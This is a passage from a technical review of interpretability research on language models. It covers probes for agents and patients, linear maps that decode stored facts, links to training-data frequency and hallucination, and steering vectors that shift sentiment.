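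In all four models, the role-reversed sentence was closer to the base sentence than the passive paraphrase was. If roles were a major part of the representation, the paraphrase should have been closer. The estimated chance of finding the role-reversed sentence closer in a randomly chosen set of sentences was between 77 and 91% for Llama 2, where it was lowest, and between 95 and 100% for BERT. These figures are for the last layer, but the pattern held in the other layers too.

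People showed the opposite pattern. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, and included unrelated pairs to hide the purpose of the study. Participants rated the passive paraphrase as more similar to the base sentence than the role-reversed sentence was, and about as similar as the active version with near-synonyms. They rated the role-reversed sentence no higher than the fourth variant, which differs from the base in words, roles and voice.

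Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these models' representations more than roles do, but vocabulary could explain much of the result. The role-reversed sentence, "The author saved the lawyer", contains exactly the same words as the base sentence, while the passive paraphrase adds "was" and "by". A plain bag of words would therefore be identical to the base for the role-reversed sentence but not for the paraphrase. Vocabulary clearly affected the similarities, because in every model both variants that reused the original nouns and verb were closer to the base than the active variant with near-synonyms.

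A low overall similarity also doesn't show that the roles are missing. Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 5 for active sentences and −5 for passive ones, and the second is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is:

base sentence = (5, 1)

role-reversed = (5, −1)

passive paraphrase = (−5, 1)

The cosine between the base and the role-reversed sentence is 24/26 ≈ 0.92, and between the base and the paraphrase it is −0.92, an extreme version of what the experiment found. Yet the second entry alone identifies the agent in every sentence. A cosine over the whole vector measures how much of the vector depends on roles, not whether a linear probe could read them.

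The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The participants answered a question about similarity, and nobody measured their neural representations. Denning and colleagues acknowledge this and point to brain-imaging studies in which linear classifiers did recover thematic roles from human brain activity.

### Classifying pairs of sentences

The second experiment looked for role information in any part of the vector. A classifier could use a shortcut on the first set of sentences, since two sentences mean the same thing if their nouns are in opposite orders and exactly one contains "by". Denning and colleagues therefore wrote sentences about giving, in 12 structures. These vary the voice, the order of the gift and the recipient, and whether the sentence is simple or a cleft. A cleft splits a clause to emphasise one part, as in "It was the man who gave the woman the milk." Each structure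 has one version in which the man gives and one in which the woman does, and the recipient counts as the patient. With 50 sets of words, this makes 12 × 2 × 50 = 1,200 sentences.

They again began with cosine similarities. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, sentences with the same roles were closer than sentences with opposite roles when their structures differed in one of the three features, but not when they differed in two or three. When the structures differed in none, sentences with opposite roles were closer in all four models. That last comparison was probably uneven, because two sentences with exactly the same structure always have opposite roles in this dataset and are identical apart from the swapped nouns.

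In the main analysis, Denning and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, to classify pairs of sentences as having the same or opposite roles. Its input was the difference between the two sentence vectors. They also tried placing the vectors side by side, with similar or weaker results. They trained the SVM on 10 of the 12 structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs.

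Many of the accuracies were above the chance level of 50%, but most were below 60%. Layer 5 of GPT-2 was the most accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were left out of training, and nearly 35% of the test rounds were at or below chance.

Denning and colleagues compared these figures with human ratings of the same kind of pair. For structures that differed in one or two features, 70.3% of participants rated the same-role pair higher than the opposite-role pair, and the paper uses this as an implicit human accuracy. It is not directly comparable with the SVM's accuracy, because the SVM had to label each pair alone, which is harder than comparing two pairs. If the ratings in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, 70.3% in a comparison corresponds to about 65% when labelling one pair at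 a time, which is within the confidence interval for GPT-2's best layer. The SVM had the advantage of training on 9,000 labelled pairs, whereas the participants were not told to attend to roles.

### Why the order of the pair matters

There is a more basic difficulty with the test. Deciding whether two sentences have the same agent is the kind of question on which, as shown earlier for TPRs, a linear score can get at most three of four cases right. Here the limit applies whatever the activations contain. Suppose that a test round uses structures s and t. Each set of words then supplies exactly four pairs:

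| Sentence with structure s | Sentence with structure t | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| man gives | man gives | same | f₁ |
| woman gives | woman gives | same | f₂ |
| man gives | woman gives | different | f₃ |
| woman gives | man gives | different | f₄ |

If the sentence with structure s always comes first in the pair, then f₁ + f₂ = f₃ + f₄ for any linear classifier, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, even if the full stop encodes the agent perfectly. If the order within each pair is random, the limit holds on average, though accuracy can vary by a few points by chance in a test round of 200 pairs.

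A linear SVM would not even get close to the limit. In training, it minimises a penalty on large weights plus the hinge loss, which for each pair is

max(0, 1 − y × score)

with y = +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Over the four pairs, the loss is at least

(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + (1 + f₃) + (1 + f₄) = 4

because the f terms cancel. An SVM with every weight at zero already has a loss of exactly 4 and pays no penalty. Training would leave the weights at zero, the SVM would give every pair the same answer, and it would score 50% in every round.

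But GPT-2's best layer actually reached 99.5% in one round, and BERT's best attention head, discussed below, averaged 79% over all rounds. So either the order of the sentences carried information about the label, or the classifier was not linear in its input.

The order of the sentences in each pair could have mattered. If a program listed the sentences in which the man gives before those in which the woman gives, and formed pairs in that order, the man's sentence would come first in every "different" pair. Subtracting the second vector from the first would then always leave "man as agent" minus "woman as agent", which a linear classifier could learn to detect. It could learn this separately for each of the 50 sets of words, because the same words appear in training and testing. Alternatively, the classifier may have been an SVM with a non-linear kernel, which could learn that a difference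 close to zero along the right direction means "same".

Denning and colleagues describe the classifier for sentence vectors as linear, but their main text doesn't specify how they ordered the sentences in a pair, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. If the order revealed the label, a consistent linear code for the agent would have been enough for a high score, so results below 60% are real evidence that the full stop lacks such a code. If the SVM was non-linear, a low score may only mean that it failed to find the relevant direction among the many ways two structures differ. Under either explanation, the experiment doesn't directly test whether a linear probe can identify the agent.

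### The attention heads in BERT

Denning and colleagues ran the same kind of classification on attention weights. They could do this only for BERT, because a left-to-right model has no weights from earlier to later words. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they recorded ten weights between the verb, the two people and the gift. They joined the ten weights from one sentence to the ten from the other, and the SVM again classified whether the roles were the same.

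The best head, in layer 11, was 79% accurate. Unlike the sentence vectors, it was almost as accurate for pairs that differed in all three structural features (78%) as for pairs that differed in none (80%). Several other heads also scored highly.

The uncertainty about pair order applies here too, but Denning and colleagues avoided it in a second analysis of this head by comparing the attention weights within individual sentences, with no pairing. The verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, as did the noun for the gift. Patients also attended more to agents than agents did to patients. These patterns held across most of the structures, wherever the agent was in the sentence.

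This second analysis is informative about linear readability as well. Attention scores are bilinear, and for two weights that come from the same verb, ignoring a constant scale factor and bias terms,

log (weight on agent / weight on patient) = x_verb · W (x_agent − x_patient)

For a given verb vector, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries in the difference between the two nouns' activations. So when the verb reliably attends more to the agent, a linear score on each noun's activation ranks the agent above the patient. The weights come from the verb and may change from sentence to sentence, so this result is weaker than a fixed "agent" direction. But the nouns' activations must differ in a way that depends on their roles, even if the summary token at the start of BERT's input doesn't record those roles in an accessible form.

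Denning and colleagues conclude that language models can extract thematic roles, but that these roles only weakly influence their sentence representations. They do not rule out that the information may be encoded non-linearly or at other tokens. The pattern in the attention head makes it more plausible that the information is at other tokens, at least for BERT. They did not intervene on the head, so it is not known whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

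Behavioural tests suggest that models use roles to some extent. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) repeated three human sentence-processing experiments on language models. The models could distinguish plausible verbs from implausible ones given who was acting on whom, but none reproduced the more selective pattern that people show.

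### Naming the subject and the object

Zhang and McCoy trained probes to identify the noun in each position of a single sentence, a task that suits a linear probe better than comparing two sentences. All their sentences follow the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with the 77 occupations and 5 verbs described earlier. Either noun could be the subject, so plausibility doesn't reveal the answer.

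The probes had 23,717 sentences for training, and the test used combinations of subject, verb and object that had not appeared in training. Zhang and McCoy list the accuracies for three embedding models, which are transformers trained to turn a whole text into a single vector:

| Model | Subject (77 options) | Verb (5 options) | Object (77 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3% | 100% | 96.5% |
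| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

(The paper labels the last row Qwen3-8B, but the description of the training suggests it is the embedding model.) Random guessing among 77 nouns would be right 1.3% of the time. A probe that could identify both nouns but not their positions would be right half the time.

They also probed the last layer at the full stop in three ordinary language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They plot the accuracies without giving exact values, and describe them as high for all models and positions. This setup is closer to that of Denning and colleagues, who probed the same token in older models.

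The probes for the subject and the object seem to rely on shared parts. Zhang and McCoy derived probes from a fitted TPR with one vector per noun, as they did for the networks that copy and reverse lists. The derived subject and object probes scored within two percentage points of the trained ones for the two larger embedding models, but for ModernBERT the derived subject probe scored 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. They also fitted the TPR on sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences with the withheld combinations, the TPR accounted for an average of 95% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors, compared with 97% on other new sentences. In the main experiment, it accounted for only 64 to 74% of the variance in the language models' vectors at the full stop.

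These results show that a single vector can encode two nouns in a way that lets a linear probe tell which is which. The probe may not be reading agenthood, however, because every sentence is active, so the subject is always both the first noun and the agent. A model that recorded only "the first occupation is linguist" and "the second occupation is student" would give the same accuracies.

The difference between position and role could also reconcile the two studies. Suppose the activation at the full stop encodes the first noun, the second noun and the voice as three separate linear features. Probes for the first and second noun would be perfect, as in Zhang and McCoy's data. A linear probe for the agent would fail on a mixture of active and passive sentences, like the four about the tiger and the panther. The activation would contain everything needed to work out who did what to whom, but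 doing so would require combining the voice with the two nouns.

Zhang and McCoy did use passives in one activation-patching experiment. They gave the model prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "linguist". They then ran a second prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist", replaced its activations at one token and layer with those from the first prompt, and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". Patching was effective at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers.

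They then calculated the change from the fitted TPR instead of copying activations. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.999 or higher in each of the three language models, so the fitted code captures a difference that affects the output.

However, the model can complete these prompts without representing any roles. The first sentence mentions two occupations and the second repeats one, so the answer is always the other. A harder prompt would mention both occupations equally often before the model has to name the one who did the seeing.

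### Distances and directions between entities

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. Their polar probe builds on the structural probe. The 2024 version used the direction between two words to identify the type of syntactic relation between them. The 2026 version applies the idea to relations that a text describes, such as who helps whom or which object is to the left of another.

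The probe takes the activations h_i and h_j at two entities and computes

δ_ij = B(h_j − h_i)

where B is a learned matrix. The length of δ_ij should indicate whether the entities are directly related, with related ones close together. Its direction should indicate the type of relation. For each type r, the probe learns a prototype vector p_r, and the score for "i stands in relation r to j" is the cosine between δ_ij and p_r.

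Take the description "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." If "follows" is (1, 0) and "helps" is (0, 1), an ideal arrangement of the three people is

pilot = (0, 0)

teacher = (1, 0)

farmer = (1, 1)

The step from the pilot to the teacher is (1, 0), which is the "follows" direction, so the pilot follows the teacher. The reverse step is (−1, 0), so the probe also distinguishes who follows from who is followed. Positions of objects on a grid can be represented the same way, with one direction for "to the right of" and another for "above".

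Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote descriptions in five domains: the order of numerical variables, spatial layouts, interactions between people, family trees and metro maps. To keep word order from revealing the relations, they shuffled the relations in each description and worded each one at random in either of two equivalent forms, such as "follows" and "is followed by". They also listed all the entities in a fixed order after the description, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and probed the activations at these later mentions, when even a left-to-right model has processed the whole description. An introduction to each description told the model to work out the relations.

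They trained the probe on 30 relational structures per domain, each described in 20 ways, and tested it on 50 new structures. In Llama 3 8B, the probe did best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the domain. In a copy of the model with random weights, both correlations were close to zero.

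Even a perfect arrangement would score below 1 on relation type, so these correlations should not be read as accuracies. In the example above, the pilot and the farmer are not directly related, so the correct value for both relation types is 0. But the step between them is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each prototype. Across all ordered pairs of different people, the rank correlation for this ideal arrangement is about 0.86. A score of 0.70 is therefore closer to ideal than it seems, though still clearly below it.

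For identifying agents and patients, the main advance over Zhang and McCoy's sentences is the mix of active and passive wording. Because of this mix, word order alone does not determine who follows whom. The probe decodes the relation from a difference between linearly transformed activations, so the model must already have combined word order with voice by that stage, at least in part. The information is in the relation between two tokens, where Wattenberg and Viégas suggested looking for it.

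The probe saw both active and passive wordings during training, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on an unfamiliar construction. It also learned separate directions for "follows" and "helps", so it could score well without a general direction from agents to patients.

### How far the polar code extends

The probe did worse as the structures grew. With two more entities, the score for relation type fell by more than half for both interactions and metro maps, even though the descriptions were still short. The drop could come from the model, which may represent the relations less accurately, or from the probe, which has to fit more entities into one arrangement.

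Rewording the relations, such as using "pursue" for "follows" and "assists" for "helps", lowered the probe's scores only modestly. Replacing the entity names with new ones lowered the scores considerably more, although they stayed well above the random baseline. Part of what the probe learned therefore seems to depend on the 13 entity names in each domain's training data, which is a concern for a method meant to read structure independently of content. Removing the introduction that told the model to work out the relations had little effect.

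For the spatial descriptions, Diego-Simón and colleagues also applied a probe trained on the templates to more natural descriptions written by a language model, and to a version in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The probe still did substantially better than chance and better than an untrained baseline. The spatial subspace also overlapped with the one for ordering variables, whereas most other pairs of domains used largely separate subspaces. This overlap makes sense because "to the right of" and "greater than" both order items along a line.

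About 32 dimensions were enough to achieve most of the performance in every domain. Scores increased with model size in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and with the amount of training in OLMo-7B. By contrast, larger models did not appear to represent roles any better in Denning and colleagues' sentence vectors.

Some structures cannot fit this kind of code at all. Consider a family tree in which m is the step from a person to their mother and f the step to their father. The father's mother is then at

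person + f + m

and the mother's father is at

person + m + f

These are two different people, but they are represented by the same point because the order of vector addition doesn't matter. Siblings are also a problem, because the step from Emily to James and the step back would both have to equal the "sibling" vector, which is possible only if the vector is zero. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave siblings no direction of their own.

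The code fails on metro maps for a related reason. Suppose lines A and B meet at two stations, three stops apart on line A and two stops apart on line B. If a and b are the steps for one stop on each line, the code requires 3a = 2b, so both lines must run in the same direction and the probe cannot distinguish them. Travel distance also depends on where one can change lines, which straight-line distance ignores. Diego-Simón and colleagues expect the code to work only within small neighbourhoods in these two domains. Metro maps did score lower on relation type. Family trees did comparatively well even in the earliest layers, probably because a first name reveals whether someone can be a mother or a father.

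The researchers also asked Llama 3 questions about the structures, such as which variable is immediately greater than y. When the probe made larger errors about relation type, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. Errors in the distances showed no such relationship.

To test for a causal effect, they converted the prototype for a relation back into a vector in the model's activation space and added it at the token for the correct answer. In the middle layers, adding the vector raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability, so the directions affect the output. But the experiment compared only adding with subtracting. A stronger test would add the vector at the token for a wrong answer and check whether the model switches to that answer, since the definition of use requires this kind of specific change.

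### Decoding the agent across unfamiliar structures

None of these three studies asks a linear probe to name the agent in a type of sentence that it was not trained on. That test would distinguish a code for roles from a code for positions. The following structures all describe the same event:

| Structure | Sentence | Position of agent | Contains "by" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The tiger punched the panther | first | no |
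| Passive | The panther was punched by the tiger | second | yes |
| Subject cleft | It was the tiger that punched the panther | first | no |
| Object cleft | It was the panther that the tiger punched | second | no |
| Passive cleft | It was the panther that was punched by the tiger | second | yes |

One could build such sentences from Zhang and McCoy's 77 occupations and a set of verbs that make sense with either noun as the agent, with each noun appearing equally often as agent and patient. Their probe, which gives each noun one score, would be trained to identify the agent instead of the subject. As in Denning and colleagues' design, it would be trained on all but one of the structures and tested on the remaining one. Some agent-patient pairs should also appear only in the test.

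Object clefts are the most useful structure to leave out because the rule "choose the first noun, unless the sentence contains 'by'" gives the right answer for the other four structures and the wrong one for every object cleft. A probe that relied on this rule would score close to 0% on object clefts. A probe that detected the two nouns but not their roles would score about 50%, so the baseline should be 50% rather than the 1.3% expected from guessing among 77 nouns.

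The choice of training sentences would matter as much as it did for truth probes. A probe trained only on active sentences would label the patient as the agent in nearly every simple passive, even if the model had a direction that identified agents accurately. The training set needs enough sentences in which the agent comes second, in more than one construction, for the probe to distinguish role from position. Researchers should also run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model.

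Researchers would need to test several layers and at least two token positions. Zhang and McCoy used the last layer, while the polar probe worked best in the middle layers. At the full stop, the probe would have to identify which noun is the agent. At a later mention of each noun, as in Diego-Simón and colleagues' prompts, a simpler probe could classify that noun as the agent or not.

If the probe identifies the agent in unfamiliar structures at the full stop, the agent is linearly readable there, and Denning and colleagues' low scores probably reflect their older models or the comparison of two sentences. If it works only at the nouns, the two sets of results differ because the researchers probed different tokens. If it fails in both places but a bilinear readout of the verb and the noun succeeds, the model's attention heads could use the roles, since they compare tokens in the same way,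 but a linear probe on any single token could not recover them.

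## Linear maps for facts learned in training

A model can work out who punched whom from a sentence that describes the punch, but to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it has to use a fact it learned in training and stores in its weights. For some relations learned in training, a single matrix reproduces most of the model's answers, but for others it reproduces almost none.

Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). The subject is the entity that the prompt is about, and the object is the answer. These terms differ from the grammatical subject and object in the previous section.

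### Replacing most of the model with a matrix

To predict "Paris", the model passes information from the token "France" through many layers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one matrix and one constant per relation could stand in for all of that processing. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject, at an early or middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, which determines the next token. Their approximation is

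o ≈ W s + b

Instead of training W, they calculated it from the model's own derivatives. Call the model's computation F, so that o = F(s). Its Jacobian matrix at a subject s₀ records how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. With W as this matrix,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W (s − s₀)

which means that b = F(s₀) − W s₀. The same method works for ordinary numbers. If F(s) = s², the derivative at 3 is 6, so F(s) ≈ 9 + 6(s − 3). At s = 3.1 this gives 9.6, very close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. An approximation from a few subjects will therefore work for distant ones only if F is close to linear over the whole range.

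Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation. The averaged matrix underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J, their main model). They then used the model's own output vectors to turn βWs + b into a prediction over the full vocabulary. A map calculated from eight countries can therefore predict a capital that belongs to none of them, which an ordinary classifier with one class per capital could not do.

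They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same token. Causality is the share of attempts in which an edit based on the map changes the model's answer as intended. For example, GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", one takes the output vector o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and calculates

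Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

The edit adds Δs to the activation at "Davis", and it succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. The experiments used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because a full inverse amplifies noise. Causality is a test of use, as defined at the start, because it requires one particular change in the output.

### How many relations pass

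Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already answered correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. Average faithfulness was 59%, and average causality was 81%.

The 48% includes grammatical relations, such as a verb and its past tense, and stereotypes, such as an occupation and a gender, as well as stored facts about the world. Only seven of the 26 factual relations passed 60% in the paper's per-relation scores. That threshold is also low for relations with few possible answers. The relation between an occupation and an age passed with 68%, but it has only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50%.

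Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. The ranking of these six relations is much the same in both models:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% | 92% |
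| Country, capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete, sport | 5 | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Star, constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Person, father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company, chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% | 5% |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, so missing facts don't explain the low score for this relation. None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of the model's answers. They noticed that the worst relations were those whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggested that such large sets of possible answers require a non-linear process spread over several layers.

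That is plausible, but the failure of this map doesn't rule out a better one. The Jacobian may not give the best matrix, and the linear regression they trained as an alternative had only eight examples to learn from. Lee and colleagues' catalogue labels the relation between company and chief executive more cautiously, as "representation not found". The causality score of 31% also suggests the map captures something about the relation.

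### Problems with the high scores

Both studies check only the first token of the answer. This matters most for the relation between people and their universities, one of the seven factual relations that passed. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match most of its answers without any information about the person. Two relations about presidents and years initially scored 100% because the first token of every answer was a space. After a correction, they scored 74% and 79%.

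The score for capitals has a different weakness. Many countries' capitals are also their largest cities, so a map that found each country's most prominent city would do well. Rohweder and colleagues assembled 22 countries where the capital is not the largest city and the model correctly names both. The map for capitals was right for only 12 of them. It was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but five of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. Its mistakes included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

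### How often the two names occur together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They used models with public training text, so they could count how often each subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared in the same training sequence. For two OLMo models, they counted these pairs at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and fitted linear maps for about two dozen factual relations at each point.

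Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone and the object alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 90% once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together roughly this often:

| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 2,000 |
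| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

It made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. The larger models needed fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds are averages over a whole relation and don't apply to individual facts. Some relations had good maps below the threshold.

A model can know a fact without having a good linear map for it. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the linear map's causality score was 44%. For national dishes, the map's causality score was higher than the model's accuracy at one stage of training, at 65% compared with 42%.

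These results don't show that frequent co-occurrence causes a linear map to form. Merullo and colleagues analysed completed training runs, and say that the cost of retraining models on altered data kept them from testing causation. Relations with frequent pairs also differ from the others in other ways. Countries, for example, are famous and have few possible capitals, and models answer questions about them more accurately. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the causality score. A causal test could train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that certain companies and their chief executives would appear together far more often in one copy's training data.

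Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker relationship in OLMo-3-7B. Co-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, below the 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. This isn't a direct replication, because they counted whole documents and measured faithfulness instead of causality. But it suggests that the strength of the effect depends on the measure.

They found a better predictor of faithfulness using a prompt that doesn't mention the relation. They gave the model the prompt "[subject] is known for", used derivatives to estimate which words the subject's activation promotes, and checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They interpret this to mean that a map works when the subject readily evokes the answer. For example, France evokes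 Paris, but few companies evoke their chief executive. This interpretation fits the co-occurrence result, since names that often appear together should evoke each other, but the evidence for it is also correlational.

### Turning a map into a direction

A relation together with one of its objects is a property of the subject, such as "located in France". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used inverted maps to find directions for such properties. For each object they calculated

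v = W⁻¹ (o − b)

averaged it over the training examples with that object, and scaled the result to length one. To find which country a new city is in, they took the inner product of the city's activation with each country's direction and chose the largest.

In Llama 2 7B, the inverted maps were 81% accurate on average across relations, compared with 73% for a linear SVM trained on the activations. They also gave better control over the output. Subtracting the original object's direction and adding a new object's direction made the new answer more likely than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the SVM's directions. This is an easier test than the one Hernandez and colleagues used, which required the new answer to be the top prediction.

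Chanin and colleagues also changed the target of the map. They took the object's activations from layer 21 instead of the last layer and averaged them over all its tokens. When they used only the first token and the last layer, accuracy was 74%, about the same as for the SVM.

They left out relations where each object has only one subject, such as capitals, because there would be no second subject on which to test the direction. Their results therefore apply to relations such as the one between a city and its country, and don't help explain the contrast between capitals and chief executives.

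### Linearity and invented answers

A map that can produce a plausible answer for any subject could also produce one for a subject that doesn't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* by asking four chat models about invented entities, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The models should decline to answer such questions, but when asked which constellation the made-up star Bolo-03459 belongs to, one answered "Scorpius".

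For each relation, they fitted a linear map to real subjects and objects by regression, and measured how much closer in direction the map brought a new subject's vector to its object's vector:

Δcos = average of [ cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o) ]

The models invented answers more often for relations with a higher Δcos, with a correlation between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model. With real subjects, wrong answers for high-Δcos relations were more often of the right kind, such as a real company when the question was who makes a product. When asked for a person's father, the models more often made up a name.

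Δcos may partly measure how similar a relation's possible answers are to each other. A map that ignored the subject and always returned the average constellation vector could score well, since that average is probably closer to any constellation's vector than a star's vector is. In one of the paper's examples, stars and constellations score 0.92, almost the same as the 0.94 for landmarks and countries. Yet in OLMo-3-7B, the Jacobian map matched the model's answer for 47% of stars but 80% of landmarks.

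Lu and colleagues report that Δcos correlates with a faithfulness score at 0.86 to 0.90 and adds information beyond simple statistics about the answers. They acknowledge that their controls don't fully separate the two explanations. They also fitted the maps only to real subjects and never intervened on them, so it is unknown whether the models use anything like these maps when they answer questions about Bolo-03459.

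### Where the relation comes from

In all of these studies, the researcher chooses the relation and marks the subject, and the map supplies the object. Rohweder and colleagues tested whether the matrix W in the map for capitals represents the relation "capital of" by combining the constant b from that map with the matrix term from the map for largest cities. The hybrid produced the correct capital for 12 of their 22 countries, as many as the original map, and the constant alone produced none. So the constant seems to select the relation, while the matrix term contributes information about the country that works for either question.

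In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. They reached a related conclusion, that the maps extract broad properties and don't encode distinct relations. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a food to its country both extract a general "country of" property.

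If the subject's activation doesn't specify which relation is in question, that information has to come from elsewhere in the prompt. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for it in the outputs of attention heads. They showed a model a sentence with two names blanked out, had it fill them in, and trained linear probes on the activations just before the second name. The probes had to choose among five relations, such as "child", after five training examples of each. These were the accuracies across four models, where guessing would give 20%:

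| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each head's output, kept separate | 90–91% |
| Combined state after attention | 75–87% |
| What each head copied from the first name | 65% |
| The same, summed over heads | 60% |

The drop in the last two rows shows that much of the evidence about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject. Popovič and Färber stress that tracing a prediction back to heads and tokens explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. In this experiment, they kept only sentences that mention the subject first, so the probe did not need to distinguish the parent from the child.

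A map for a stored relation can contradict the text. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time for the model to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. The map is therefore useful for detecting when a model's output conflicts with what it has stored, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know what the prompt asserts about England. Recovering asserted relations is closer to the task of the polar probe in the previous section, which read who follows whom from descriptions of people the model had never encountered.

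## Steering vectors and what adding a direction changes

To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues calculated an edit specific to that subject and answer. A steering vector is simpler because researchers compute it once and add it whatever the prompt is about. Adding it can change some properties of a text, but swapping the agent and the patient of a sentence this way is much harder.

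### Making and applying the vector

The usual steering vector v is the same difference of means that serves as a probe, the mean activation on positive examples minus the mean on negative ones. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting a model's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love". When they added this vector to the activations near the start of the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For demonstrations like this, they generated three continuations and showed the most compelling one, so their measurements are better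 evidence than these examples.

The two prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to love or hate. The common later recipe, summarised in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token during generation. Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair, so if the positive examples are usually longer, v will partly be a direction for length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the differences that can contaminate a vector, and treats the choice of examples as a central problem in steering.

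Researchers usually choose which layer to add a steering vector to by trying them all. Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings had some effect at the first layer of GPT-2 XL and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. It was less effective when added at later layers.

The steering strength α matters because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Suppose the activation h has length 10, and the steering vector v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. With α = 5, the activation turns by 27° and its length grows to 11.2. With α = 20, it turns by 63° and its length grows to 22.4. Most transformer blocks rescale their input to a standard length, which shrinks h, and with it everything the model had already computed about the text, to 89% of its former size when α = 5 and 45%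 when α = 20. This is probably one reason strong steering makes text worse. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two effects in seven models. Concepts depended mainly on the angle, but the length affected how stable the steering was, so the paper recommends setting the two separately.

### Sentiment and truthfulness

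Turner and colleagues tested sentiment steering by having models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier labeled the sentiment of each continuation, and a GPT-3 model measured disfluency, meaning how improbable the text was under that model.

| Model | Intended change | Success without steering | Success with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
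| OPT | negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT | positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
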